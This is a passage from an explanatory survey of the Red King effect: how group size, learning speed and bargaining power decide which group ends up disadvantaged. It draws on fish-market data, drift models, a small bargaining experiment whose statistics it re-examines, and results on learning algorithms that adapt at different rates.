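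The 2011 paper applies the theory to the Fulton fish market in New York, where Asian buyers paid white sellers significantly less than white buyers did for the same fish. Gallo suggests that the Asian buyers formed a denser network and shared news about prices faster. His evidence is that the price difference appeared only after a few hours of trading and that prices became more uniform over time among Asian buyers but not among white buyers.

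These observations fit an advantage from shared information, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem. The theorem concerns the convention that errors select over a very long time, and this price difference developed within hours. Gallo also had no map of who talked to whom in the market, and took the density of the Asian network from sociological studies of immigrant communities.

In Gallo's model, buyers and sellers reach an equal split if they belong to one network, all have the same number of links, and the two sides are otherwise alike. Giving the disadvantaged side access to the same information could therefore remove this source of inequality. This access would have to reach the least connected members, because adding links for members who already have many wouldn't change the outcome.

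### Chance in small populations

People disturb a convention by making mistakes in Young's and Gallo's models, while in biology random births and deaths can disturb one. Veller and colleagues gave each species in Bergstrom and Lachmann's game a fixed number of individuals. At each step, one individual reproduces and one dies. Individuals with higher payoffs are more likely to reproduce, but any individual can, and the offspring occasionally mutates to the other strategy. A strategy that lowers its bearers' payoff can therefore take over a population by chance, which biologists call drift.

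The table shows whether the faster or the slower species benefits under each possible cause of faster evolution. Here k is the payoff each individual gets when both yield, and "small" and "large" k mean roughly below and above 1.

| Reason for faster evolution | Small k, short run | Small k, long run | Large k, short run | Large k, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter generations | Faster | Neither | Slower | Neither |
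| More mutations | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Stronger selection | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |
| Larger population | Faster | Slower | Slower | Faster |

The short-run results come from simulations of 50 generations and resemble Bergstrom and Lachmann's. The long-run results apply when mutations are rare, and they describe how much time the species spend at each arrangement, regardless of where they started. In the long run, generation time no longer gives an advantage, and the advantages from selection strength and population size are reversed.

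The reversal occurs because moving from one arrangement to the other takes two steps. First, one species must change its strategy even though this lowers its payoff, which happens only by drift. Selection then favours the other species adapting to the change. The first step is much harder, so the outcome depends mainly on which species can take it more easily.

With k = 1.5, the easiest first step is for the species that gets 2 to start yielding, since its payoff falls only to 1.5. This mistake spreads by chance more often in a small population than in a large one. With the selection strength that Veller and colleagues use in their main examples, a single yielding mutant takes over a population of 50 about once in 93 times, but a population of 250 only about once in 13,400. The smaller species therefore loses its preferred arrangement more often, and the larger one does better in the long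 run.

With k = 0.5, the same step would reduce the payoff from 2 to 0.5. It is now easier for the disadvantaged species to begin insisting, which reduces its payoff only from 1 to 0. A small population is again more likely to make this mistake, but here the smaller species benefits because the mistake moves it out of an arrangement that gives it the lower payoff.

Mutation rate and generation time make no difference in the long run because their effects cancel out. A species with more mutations causes a larger share of the shifts into its preferred arrangement, and an equally large share of the shifts out of it. Small differences in selection strength or population size, by contrast, have large effects. With 100 individuals in each species and k = 1.5, making selection about 7 per cent stronger in one species raised the ratio of time at its preferred arrangement to time at the other arrangement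 by 35 per cent. Adding five individuals had an effect of similar size.

With 50 individuals in each species, the long run began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. The waiting time grows exponentially with population size and selection strength, so large populations under strong selection will in practice stay at the first arrangement they reach. The short-run columns are the relevant ones for these populations.

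These results don't carry over directly to minorities. In Veller and colleagues' model, individuals interact only with the other species, and members of a small population do so no more often than members of a large one. A small population evolves more slowly because chance plays a larger part in it, which makes selection less effective. In Bruner's and O'Connor's models, a minority learns faster because most of its meetings are with the majority. Being small therefore has opposite effects on speed in the two settings and, in the short run, on who benefits.

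With k = 1.5, the larger population does better in the long run, just as the majority does in the cultural case. But here the cause is different, because the small species loses its preferred arrangement by drift. Something like drift could also occur in a small group of people who sometimes copy each other at random. A model of such a minority would have to include both drift and the difference in how often the groups meet.

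## Experiments with people

In *On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) had 112 people bargain for real money to test whether people learn in a way that produces the cultural Red King effect.

### The design

The experiment had 14 sessions, each with eight people and 100 rounds. At the start of each session, the software randomly put six people in a majority and two in a minority, and the groups stayed the same throughout. In every round, each minority member met a randomly chosen majority member, and each chose 4 or 6.

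| | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **4** | 4, 4 | **4, 6** |
| **6** | **6, 4** | 0, 0 |

The bold cells are the two pure equilibria, and each gives one side more than the other. Demanding 6 earns more on average than the safe demand of 4 only if more than two thirds of one's partners demand 4. The two-player snowdrift game, where the slower side has the advantage, has the same threshold.

People met only members of the other group, so two pairs played in each round while four majority members waited. Minority members therefore played all 100 rounds, and majority members played about 33 each. This reproduces the difference in how often minority and majority members meet the other group, and nobody has to learn a separate way of treating their own group.

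Mohseni and colleagues did not tell the participants that there were groups, because people often change their behaviour when they know they belong to one. The researchers also left the word "demand" out of the instructions and asked people to choose 4 or 6. Participants could learn only from what happened to them, so the experiment isolates the effect of unequal contact. It doesn't test whether people would learn to treat a visible group differently.

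Participants received $7 plus their average payoff from five randomly chosen rounds, up to $6 more. The first ten sessions ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Because of a software change there, the researchers had to hold the last four in a laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. They found no significant difference between the two settings, but with only four laboratory sessions they could have detected only a very large one.

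The researchers also simulated the experiment with eight agents who respond to a limited memory of past meetings. With six agents in the majority and two in the minority, 65 per cent of the runs ended with the majority demanding 6 and the minority demanding 4. They warn against taking this figure very seriously, because people do not learn in quite the way the agents do.

### What the participants did

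In the last 20 rounds, 69 per cent of minority members' choices were demands for 4, compared with 50 per cent of majority members' choices. The difference was only 2 percentage points in the first 20 rounds, so nearly all of the final gap developed during play, as the theory predicts.

Partners' payoffs differ only when one demands 6 and the other demands 4, and the difference is then 2 units. A gap of 19 percentage points in low demands therefore means minority members earned about 0.4 units less per meeting. If every session had ended at the convention that favours the majority, they would have earned 2 units less.

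Results varied across the 14 sessions. The minority made more low demands than the majority in nine of them. In session 12, the groups came close to a perfect convention, with the minority always demanding 4 and the majority demanding 6 in 92 per cent of its choices. The pattern reversed in session 14, where the minority demanded 4 in only 30 per cent of its choices and the majority did so in 71 per cent. The gap in low demands exceeded 25 percentage points at the minority's expense in seven sessions, and at the majority's expense only in session 14.

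Some participants demanded 4 throughout without ever trying 6, and others kept demanding 6 even when it cost them money. A stubborn person has more influence in the minority, because each majority member has only two possible partners, while each minority member has six. The temperaments of two people could therefore decide a whole session, which is probably one reason the results varied so much.

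### Checking the statistics

Mohseni and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the gap in the last 20 rounds. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if group size made no difference. The average gap was 0.19, with a variance of 0.14 across the 14 sessions, which gives

t = 0.19 / √(0.14/14) = 1.9

With 13 degrees of freedom, this corresponds to a p-value of 0.04 in a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. A two-sided test, which also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, gives about 0.08. The one-sided test is defensible because the theory predicted the direction in advance, but the result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

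The figures for the individual sessions are slightly more favourable. Their average gap is 0.21, and the same calculation gives t = 2.2 and a two-sided p-value of 0.046. However, leaving out a single session can change the p-value considerably. It rises to about 0.09 without session 12 and falls to about 0.01 without session 14.

Nine of the 14 sessions went in the predicted direction. That is 64 per cent, almost exactly the simulated figure, but it is weak evidence by itself, because 14 tosses of a fair coin produce nine or more heads about 21 per cent of the time. The case for an effect depends on the size of the gaps in the sessions where the minority did worse.

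The reported p-value for the growth of the gap from 0.02 to 0.19 is 0.027. This is also one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.054. The test adds little independent evidence because the gap started near zero, so its increase is almost the same as its final size. The test does count against the possibility that the minorities happened to contain more people who preferred low demands from the start.

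The researchers also report a Bayes factor of 3.39, meaning that the data are 3.39 times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. The test's power was 0.58, so if the true gap were as large as the observed one, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only 58 per cent of the time. Mohseni and colleagues therefore call their result suggestive rather than conclusive. Small experiments that reach significance also tend to overestimate the effect, so the true gap may well be smaller than 0.19. Even if the gap is 0.19, a new experiment would need about 33 sessions, or 264 people, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a two-sided test.

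### Why majority members often kept demanding 4

In the models, the majority learns to demand 6 once the minority has settled for 4, but many majority members in the experiment didn't. The table shows the last 20 rounds of the four sessions the researchers single out, with session 12 for comparison. The last column is the average payoff a majority member could expect from demanding 6, calculated from the minority's behaviour.

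| Session | Minority demands 4 | Majority demands 4 | Expected payoff of 6 for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 44% | 5.4 |
| 7 | 85% | 42% | 5.1 |
| 8 | 80% | 47% | 4.8 |
| 9 | 100% | 26% | 6.0 |
| 12 | 100% | 8% | 6.0 |

In all five, demanding 6 would have earned more than demanding the safe 4. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that some people may have disliked getting more than their partner, or may have preferred a certain 4 to a risky 6. Both motives are plausible, and the experiment can't distinguish them because either would lead someone to demand 4.

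In most of the other sessions, majority members had little or nothing to gain by demanding 6. On average across all 14 sessions, the minority demanded 4 in 69 per cent of its choices, so a demand of 6 would have earned a majority member about 4.1 units instead of 4. Few people would notice that difference in 33 rounds.

The majority's lack of experience could also account for part of the average gap. By the end of a session, a majority member had played about as often as a minority member had by round 33. If people in both groups gradually stopped demanding 6 after a few meetings that paid nothing, the minority would demand it less often at round 100 simply because they had played more, even if no convention was forming. This can't explain the whole gap, since the majority in session 12 almost always demanded 6.

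Longer sessions would help tell the two explanations apart. If the minority is ahead only because it has had more practice, the gap should shrink as the majority catches up. If a convention is forming, the gap should keep growing as more majority members learn that 6 succeeds.

### What leaving out the equal split means

The researchers deliberately removed the option to demand 5, because people in laboratory experiments strongly favor fair divisions, and this might have hidden the effect of group size. The two groups could therefore reach only unequal conventions. The experiment tests which group gets less when one of them has to, but it doesn't show how often inequality would arise if people could split equally.

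That second question matters at least as much outside the laboratory. In Bruner's simulations, most of the minority's added disadvantage comes from runs that would otherwise have reached the equal split. Real people might choose 5 so readily from the first round that a difference in learning speed would have no time to affect the outcome. Mohseni and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply as directly when a fair division is possible.

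Fairness could still influence the participants in the simplified game. Two people who both demand 4 earn the same amount, so anyone who didn't want to earn more than a partner could always demand 4. This would have weakened the effect if many majority members did it.

### Gallo's experiment with networks

In another experiment, Gallo tested whether a group gets a better deal when its members are well informed about past bargains, as his theory of bargaining between networks predicts. The participants played buyers in groups of six, and a computer played the seller. Each person kept the same position in a network for 50 rounds. Before making a demand, they saw a random sample of what the seller had demanded from the people they were linked to, and nothing else about earlier deals.

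Gallo compared four networks. In one, everyone had four links. Another was a ring, in which everyone had two. The third was a ring of four people with two more attached to it by one link each, and the last was a star, with one person linked to all five others.

| Network | Links in total | Links of the least connected member | Demands that buyers settled on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four links each | 12 | 4 | Highest |
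| Ring | 6 | 2 | Intermediate |
| Ring of four with two attached | 6 | 1 | Lowest |
| Star | 5 | 1 | Lowest |

The two networks in the middle rows have the same number of links, so the total amount of contact can't explain why people in the ring did better. Unlike the other network, the ring has no member with only one source of information. Demands in the star and in the ring of four with two people attached were statistically indistinguishable, which also fits the prediction that the least connected members determine the result for everyone.

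Gallo found that a person's own position in the network did not affect the outcome. The person at the centre of the star, who had five sources of information, got no better a deal than the people at its edge.

The experiment supports the predicted order of the networks, but it lasted only 50 rounds, and the theory is about the very long run. Because a computer played the seller, the results also don't show how human sellers would respond to better-informed buyers.

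Gallo's experiment does not test the cultural Red King effect either, since every group had six members and only one side consisted of people. Its results do not necessarily conflict with those of the first experiment, because the participants differed in different ways. In the first experiment, minority members had more meetings to learn from and did worse, but participants also differed in how soon they adapted to a population that had not yet settled on a convention. In Gallo's, better-informed buyers did better, and the buyers differed only in how much they heard about past deals.

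### Replications and further tests

No replication of the experiment by Mohseni and colleagues appears to have been published by late 2026. The field experiment *The Effect of Network Degree on Bargaining* addresses a question closer to Gallo's, because it studies how many links people have rather than the relative size of two groups. The direct evidence that group size alone can disadvantage a minority of real people therefore still comes from the 14 sessions that Mohseni and colleagues ran.

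Repeating the design with more sessions would give a better estimate of the gap. Adding the demand for 5 would show whether the effect survives when people can be fair without giving anything up. A third experiment could keep six people in the majority and two in the minority but let them choose between 2 and 8. Demanding 8 is then the better choice if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time, so the minority should come out ahead. If the minority again made more low demands than the majority, greater practice or a growing preference for the safe choice would be a more likely cause than the mechanism in the models.

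## What the effect can explain about inequality between groups

Bruner claims only that belonging to a minority can be enough to put people at a disadvantage. He says he is not arguing that this mechanism causes most real cases, so how often group size matters in practice remains an open question. Later papers have applied the effect and similar mechanisms to particular settings, most often universities.

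### Credit for joint research

Researchers who write a paper together have to agree on how to divide the work and whose name comes first. Rubin and O'Connor treat this as a demand game. Someone who does most of the work and asks to be first author makes a Medium demand, and someone who does more of the work but accepts being second author makes a Low demand. They cite studies showing that women in many disciplines are less likely than men to hold prestigious author positions, and that women in the early years of a biology PhD put in more work than men but become authors less often.

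O'Connor and Bruner modelled academic communities in which people could also work alone. Minority members who got the smaller share of the reward from joint work learned to work alone more often. Rubin and O'Connor then asked whom people choose as partners once an unequal convention exists. In their model, partners from the same group each get 5 from a joint project. In a mixed project, the majority member gets 6 and the minority member gets 4. Each person can have only a limited number of projects. Either partner can end a project, but both must agree to start one.

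At first, people accept any partner, because 4 units are better than none. Once minority members have no room left, they replace majority partners with partners from their own group whenever they can, even though the majority partners would like to keep working with them. In simulations with up to 100 researchers, at least 95 per cent of the projects ended up within groups if the minority was large enough to fill all its members' places.

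A very small minority can't escape in this way. If it has five members with room for ten projects each, a member can work with at most four others from the group. Members therefore still gain by accepting 4 units from majority partners on their remaining projects.

In a fully separated network, nobody gets the smaller share any more. A survey of how coauthors divide credit would find nothing unfair, even though unfair division had caused the separation. But groups may also separate because people prefer to work with others like themselves, as Rubin and O'Connor acknowledge, and we can't tell which cause was at work from a record of who publishes with whom.

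Unequal credit can also arise without bargaining. Rubin and O'Connor cite research by Sarsons and colleagues on economics, where papers usually list authors alphabetically. Coauthoring reduced women's chances of getting tenure but not men's, and the reduction was smaller when the women's coauthors were also women. In this case, the people who judge the work appear to assign credit unequally, whatever the coauthors agreed.

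### Who gives up first authorship

Groups can also differ in reactivity because they have different amounts at stake. Handfield and Zollman (2025), in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, model a junior and a senior researcher who must agree on an authorship norm before they work together. Under one norm, whoever contributes more is listed first. Under the other, the junior researcher is always listed first and the senior one last, as in many biological sciences. Readers sometimes give the first author all the credit, so each researcher prefers the norm that puts them first more often.

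The collaboration fails only if both insist on the norm they prefer. If each offers the other's preferred norm, they toss a coin. Giving way is therefore safe, and the result is better when the other side gives way too. The snowdrift game has the same structure, and there the slower side has the advantage.

Most of the value added by working together goes to whoever contributes more, so that person loses more if the collaboration fails. When seniors are likely to contribute more, they adapt faster and learn to accept the norm that puts juniors first. When juniors are likely to contribute more, they are the ones who give way, and the contribution-based norm becomes more likely. (One sentence in the paper has the juniors holding out for the contribution-based norm, but in the model they prefer the other one.)

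Handfield and Zollman suggest that this could explain why the senior author often comes last in laboratory sciences. Seniors in these fields run several teams, and their grants and reputations depend on steady publication. But juniors have less secure jobs, which could put them under more pressure. Handfield and Zollman leave which of these matters more as an empirical question. Until someone measures it, the match with laboratory sciences is weak evidence, because the model could also have fit the opposite pattern. The example does show that the slower side need not have higher status.

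### People in two minorities at once

Black women in a mostly white and male profession belong to two minorities. O'Connor and colleagues asked whether such people do worse than the two separate disadvantages would lead us to expect. They used a game in which players can demand only 4 or 6, where race matters in bargaining at work and gender matters in bargaining in the marketplace. The labels are just examples, and the groups differ only in size.

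In the simplest version, people copy anyone of their own race at work and anyone of their own gender in the marketplace. At the largest size differences, white men demanded 6 in both settings in about 45 per cent of runs, and black women did so in 11 per cent. In a single game of this kind, a very large majority has a two-thirds chance of getting 6, and a very small minority has a one-third chance. The squares of these chances are close to the figures for both settings, as two separate Red King effects would produce. O'Connor and colleagues agree that this version is arguably not a case of special disadvantage.

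In the next version, people copy only those who share both their race and gender. The figures change to 76 per cent for white men and 1.5 per cent for black women. O'Connor and colleagues attribute this to a larger gap in learning speed, since the smallest group now learns separately from the others.

Another model used a single setting in which each of the four groups treats each of the others differently. When white men made up 81 per cent of the population and black women 1 per cent, white men demanded 6 from other groups 90 per cent of the time, while black women did so 9 per cent of the time.

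O'Connor and colleagues define special disadvantage as disadvantage beyond what two independent sources would produce together. In their example, an employer discriminates against black people with a probability of 20 per cent and, independently, against women with the same probability, so a black woman faces discrimination with a probability of 36 per cent. Some of their models produce more disadvantage than this kind of benchmark predicts. In one that combines small numbers at work with a weak bargaining position at home, the benchmark is 69 per cent and the simulated figure is 75 per cent.

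The size of the effect depends heavily on whom people copy. People plausibly learn most from those who resemble them, but in a workplace of 50, a member of a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population may have no one else from that group to learn from. They would then have to learn from people outside the group or from their own experience. The equations avoid this problem by assuming infinitely large groups, so the 1.5 per cent figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for actual workplaces.

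### Large groups that get less

A small group can dominate a larger one, as white minorities did under slavery. Hicks (2019), in *White Supremacy and Evolutionary Games*, points out that white people were a minority in South Carolina from about 1708 to about 1910. In 1788, Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about 25,000 Europeans, 22,000 free people of colour and 700,000 slaves. The Europeans were about 3 per cent of the population, but they took the wealth. Hicks concludes that power, rather than population share, explains this.

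The philosopher Ann Cudd defended O'Connor's models against a related objection, arguing that historical violence and greed reinforce the explanation rather than nullify it. That may be true where the powerful group is also the larger one. In Saint-Domingue, the smaller group held power, which worked against any effect of size. O'Connor writes that models in which people bargain freely do not capture the oppression in colonial history.

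Bargaining models usually represent power by the disagreement point, the payoff a side receives if no deal is reached. Having savings or another job offer raises a person's disagreement point, and making a credible threat lowers the other side's. A calculation that isn't in these papers shows how much power would offset the effect of size. It uses the earlier limiting case of a tiny, fast-learning minority, but the only demands are 4 and 6, and the majority gets nothing without a deal.

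| Minority's payoff without a deal | Share of the majority that must demand 4 for 6 to be the minority's best demand | Minority's chance of getting 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 3.9 | 5% | 95% |

A disagreement point of 2 units is enough to cancel the minority's disadvantage, and at 3 the minority is as well placed as the majority was at the start. In O'Connor and colleagues' models that combine the two causes, power also has the stronger effect. It can create inequality even between groups of equal size. When O'Connor and colleagues gave white men a disagreement point of 3, black women 0, and white women and black men 2.5, black women demanded 6 from other groups only about 1 per cent of the time.

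Power affects who concedes partly by changing how quickly people adapt. O'Connor explains that powerful people lower their demands more slowly because they lose little when bargaining fails. The senior researchers in the authorship model adapt quickly because they have a lot to lose. To predict who will concede in a real case, it may therefore be more useful to know which group needs the deals more than to know which group is smaller.

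Women are about half of most populations, so group size can't explain why they would get less in general. It could matter in occupations where women are rare. A household with one man and one woman has no minority, and O'Connor and colleagues represent gender there as a difference in power. Economists had modeled households this way, reasoning that women were often economically and legally worse off after a divorce.

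Small initial advantages can also grow. In one of O'Connor's models, a group that gets more now has a higher disagreement point later, and one group always ends up permanently ahead. In another, by LaCroix and O'Connor, only some members of a group are powerful, but people who have bargained with them treat the rest of the group the same way, so the whole group can benefit. Group size might therefore start an inequality that power later maintains. A researcher who studied the groups only at that later stage would find a difference in wealth and could easily miss its original cause.

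### Other ways in which size can matter

A smaller group may also get less for reasons other than slow learning by the majority. Northwestern University's *Minority groups receive fewer opportunities at work, despite ‘colorblind’ argument* (2025) describes research by Chika Okafor on how social networks in labour markets disadvantage a group simply because it is smaller. For example, if people hear about jobs from friends and most friendships are within groups, members of a small group may hear about fewer jobs even if no bargaining takes place.

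The Tinbergen Institute, a Dutch economics institute, describes a model and laboratory experiment in which people invest in dealing with others. They invest more in cooperating with members of the majority when cooperation pays, and more in competing against them when competition pays. As predicted, minority participants earned less than the majority in the cooperative setting and more in the competitive one, and the gap was larger when the minority was smaller. Both this experiment and the one by Mohseni and colleagues provide evidence that group size can affect earnings, but they test different mechanisms.

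If shared job information causes the gap, giving everyone access to the same vacancies should narrow it. If a bargaining convention causes the gap, it should remain among people who already have the same jobs and work on the same projects.

### What simple models can explain

O'Connor and colleagues argue that very simple models can suggest hypotheses, make vague concepts precise and show how little is needed to produce an effect. They are responding to Roberto Fumagalli, who argues that "minimal models", which resemble nothing in the world, cannot teach us about it. The agents in their own models have no prejudices or stereotypes, so if disadvantage still emerges, prejudice can't be necessary for it.

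This is a good reply to Fumagalli's general claim, since one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is necessary. But it doesn't provide the evidence Watkins and Smead ask for, that real groups play games with these payoffs.

O'Connor and colleagues predict that small or powerless groups whose members share two identities will be especially disadvantaged wherever they divide resources with larger or stronger groups. They add that if this prediction failed, it might be a problem for intersectionality theory, the wider body of work on overlapping forms of oppression. The failure would be a more direct problem for their bargaining models, because people can suffer from overlapping forms of oppression for reasons unrelated to learning speed.

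For now, the effect is a possible explanation for inequality where people bargain often, recognise each other's groups and have similar alternatives if a deal fails. Plantation slavery met almost none of these conditions. A university department might meet all of them, but the published evidence on academic credit doesn't yet separate the effect from discrimination by readers, differences in seniority or conventions brought in from outside.

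### The argument about Nozick

Mohseni and colleagues use these results to challenge Robert Nozick's historical theory of justice. For Nozick, whether a distribution of wealth is just depends on how it came about, not on who ends up with how much. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A distribution is just if people acquired their original holdings justly and every later transfer was just.
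2. People meet these conditions when they produce something together and divide it on terms they all accept.
3. Such deals can leave one race or gender with less than another, even if nobody is forced or prejudiced.
4. Race and gender should not be important determinants of how much people have.

The first three premises imply that a distribution can be just even if it gives people less because of their race or gender. The fourth implies that no such distribution is just. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that philosophers cannot consistently accept both Nozick's theory and the fourth premise.

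They don't expect this to persuade committed libertarians, who can reject the fourth premise. On the libertarian view, nobody has a right to another person's cooperation on particular terms, and someone who accepts 4 units is still better off than with no deal. Nozick also objected to theories that require a particular pattern of wealth, because maintaining the pattern means continually interfering with voluntary exchange. A libertarian can add that much real inequality goes back to slavery and theft, which Nozick's theory requires people to rectify. That is a fair point about history, but the argument concerns inequality that arises without such wrongs.

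Others might reject the second premise. If everyone in the majority demands 6, a minority member who asks for an equal share gets nothing, so accepting 4 may not be a free choice in the sense that justice requires. O'Connor says only that the models "arguably" represent a just process, and notes that Nozick is not very specific about what such a process involves.

Mohseni and colleagues claim that inequality of this kind emerges with high probability, which is a stronger claim than the third premise. Their experiment can't support it, because they removed the equal split, but the argument requires only that such inequality be possible. The economist Kenneth Arrow had raised the same worry in 1978, with the example of a dominant group whose members each decide to trade with a minority only on very unfavourable terms. A defender of Nozick could have replied that the injustice lay in those traders'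 motives. That reply doesn't work for the Red King models, because their traders have no ill will and only learn what benefits them.

### What follows for policy

O'Connor expects anti-bias training to have limited effects on an established convention. If the convention gives the majority 6 and the minority 4, a majority member who has no prejudice left still gets the most by demanding 6. Since nobody gains by abandoning the convention alone, she recommends places where members of disadvantaged groups can meet and coordinate.

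Reducing bias may still be useful. In O'Connor's simulations, suspicion of strangers greatly increased the majority's chance of getting High, so less suspicion could help before a convention has formed. Training might also persuade people to prefer a fair division to a larger share. Their payoffs would then differ from those in the table, and the unequal split might no longer be an equilibrium. The models take people's preferences as given, so we would need experiments to find out whether training has this effect.

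In her interview with Nautilus, O'Connor says that explicit social rules are among the best ways to deal with a particular case of inequity. If a rule fixes the division in advance, the groups have nothing to bargain over, so it no longer matters which one learns faster. The rule also applies to everyone at once, so no one has to lose out by being the first to demand more.

Alphabetical authorship prevents coauthors from bargaining over the order of names, yet women in economics still seem to have received less credit than men for joint work. In a second model, Handfield and Zollman find that rules that ignore contributions also discourage collaboration, because people who do most of the work may get no recognition for it. Requiring coauthors to report who did what would avoid this problem, but they could then bargain over the report.

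Subsidies for mixed teams have a different drawback, which is that most of the gain can go to the group that already gets more. Suppose that a project within one group is worth 10 units, split equally, and that minority members get 40 per cent of the credit in mixed projects. Rubin and O'Connor show that if a grant raises the value of a mixed project to 14 units, minority members will join because they get 5.6 instead of 5, while their majority partners get 8.4 instead of 5. If the minority's share were only 30 per cent, a mixed project would have to be worth about 17 units before minority members would join.

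O'Connor also recommends redistributing wealth and protecting the political influence of disadvantaged groups, which would raise their disagreement points. In the 4–6 game, this helps most before a convention forms. Once the majority always demands 6, a minority member with a disagreement point of 2 still does better by accepting 4. But a member who refuses loses only 2 units per meeting, compared with 4 if the disagreement point were 0, so the group can keep refusing for longer.

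She warns that no reform is likely to be permanent and compares inequity to a hydra whose heads grow back. Her models support this more clearly for new settings than for old ones. When people enter a new profession or begin to divide a new kind of resource, they have to form a new convention, which may be unequal. But where both groups already demand 5, the equal split is also self-enforcing.

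## Learning algorithms that adapt at different speeds

Bergstrom and Lachmann set each species' speed with a multiplier, and Veller and colleagues objected that this multiplier has no clear biological meaning. Many learning algorithms do contain such a multiplier. It is called the learning rate, and it determines how far an algorithm changes its behaviour in response to a given result. Under gradient ascent, one of the simplest learning rules, the probability of choosing an action changes at each step as follows:

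new probability = old probability + learning rate × slope

The slope is how steeply the payoff rises as the action becomes more probable. If the slope is 2, a learning rate of 0.01 raises the probability by 2 percentage points, and a rate of 0.1 raises it by 20.

If the slope is zero, the probability doesn't change at any learning rate, so a difference in speed doesn't create or remove equilibria, but it can affect which equilibrium the algorithms reach. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) simulates two players who each want to be near a particular location but far from each other. Unequal learning rates distort the basins of attraction, as they do in the biological model.

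### The slower player as leader

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to an action, and the other (the follower) responds to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) argues that when an algorithm classifies people who adapt to it, relative speed determines who leads. Suppose spammers redesign their emails once a week. If a company leaves its spam filter unchanged for months, the spammers respond to the filter, so the company leads. If the company retrains the filter every few hours, the filter soon adapts to each new design, so the spammers lead. They then do best by choosing a design that will still work after the filter has changed.

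Zrnic and colleagues treat the people as a single player and prove that, if the two sides' speeds differ enough, play converges to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. But a side can sometimes do better by following. In one standard classification problem, both sides do better when the people lead, so the company gains by adapting faster than they do.

Engineers also build this arrangement into their systems. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two parts of a learning system different learning rates, so that the faster part can keep up with the best response to the slower one. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses a faster follower in a method for aligning AI systems with preferences, because this reduces the error in the values the leader learns from. In both systems, the designer chooses in advance which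 part leads and uses the difference in speed to compute a solution.

The proof by Zrnic and colleagues depends on the slower side judging each action by its result after the faster side has adapted. In the coffeehouse and teahouse game, such a player could go to the coffeehouse until the other player followed, do the same with the teahouse, and then choose the place that had given the higher payoff. A slow population in the Red King models, like many learning algorithms, instead moves towards whichever action has the higher payoff at the moment, without making this comparison.

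### A faster algorithm that gets its way

Xu, Yachbes and Zhang (2024), in *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms*, found that a slower algorithm can end up as the follower. They used a battle of the sexes with a larger conflict of interest than Bruner's:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | **1, 0.1** | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | **0.1, 1** |

The researchers compared two algorithms with different guarantees. A no-regret algorithm does about as well in the long run as the best single action would have done against the same opponent. A no-swap-regret algorithm has a stronger guarantee, because it also could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. They had expected the stronger guarantee to help, but the no-swap-regret algorithm usually earned less.

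The reason was its speed. Their no-swap-regret algorithm runs one copy of the simpler algorithm for each available action and divides the feedback among the copies, so with two actions it learns about half as fast, at least at the start. Xu and colleagues then raised its learning rate to compensate. The table gives average payoffs per turn over 1,000 turns.

| Pairing | First player | Second player |
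|---|---|---|
| Two simple algorithms | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Simple algorithm and slower no-swap-regret algorithm | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| The same pairing with speeds matched | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are averages over 100 runs, and the third is an average over 1,000. If every run ends at one of the two equilibria, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.09 between two equally good players over 100 runs, which is the gap in the first row. The gap in the second row is 0.34, nearly four times as large, and it almost disappears in the third row. This is good evidence that speed, not the type of guarantee, caused the difference.

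Speed helped because each player's best action depends on what the other does. The first player's favourite action is A. If the second player chooses A with probability q, the first player earns q on average from A and 0.1 × (1 − q) from B, so A is better when q is above 1/11. Both algorithms begin by choosing at random, so each at first earns ten times as much from its own favourite as from the other action. The faster one settles on its favourite first, and the slower one then does best by choosing the same action.

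An average of 0.70 means the faster algorithm got its preferred equilibrium in about two thirds of the runs. It did not always win, probably because each learning step was large. At the learning rate in these runs, one complete failure halves the weight an algorithm gives an action, so a few early choices could decide a run.

This is a Red Queen result between two players, and it has the same direction as Bruner's finding that a small minority tends to win the battle of the sexes. It also fits the rule that Gokhale and Traulsen used for species. Applied here, the rule is that the faster side gains when the share that insists on its preferred arrangement is above one half at the interior rest point. That share is 10/11, or about 0.91, because each player does better with its favourite action as long as the opponent insists on its own favourite less than 10/11 of the time.

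The outcome depends on the algorithms' starting behaviour as well as the payoffs. If both began by choosing their favourites more than 10/11 of the time, each would get a higher payoff by giving way. The faster one would give way first, so the slower one would get its preferred equilibrium. Xu and colleagues make the same point without calculating the threshold.

Speed had different effects in their other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more, both algorithms quickly learned to defect and earned 0.11 each. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the faster algorithm earned 0.41 and the slower one 0.01. The faster one learned sooner to bid the item's full value, which left the other nothing to gain. When the researchers tried to match the speeds in this auction, they overcorrected and made the no-swap-regret algorithm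 faster. It then earned 0.16 and its opponent 0.03.

### Unequal bargains at equal speeds

Two learning algorithms can reach an unequal bargain even when they learn at the same speed. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) studies a firm and a job candidate who bargain over the value the candidate's work would create. Both use the same learning algorithm with the same settings. In the simplest version, the firm offers the candidate a share, and the candidate sets the lowest share they would accept. If the offer is below that minimum, both get nothing.

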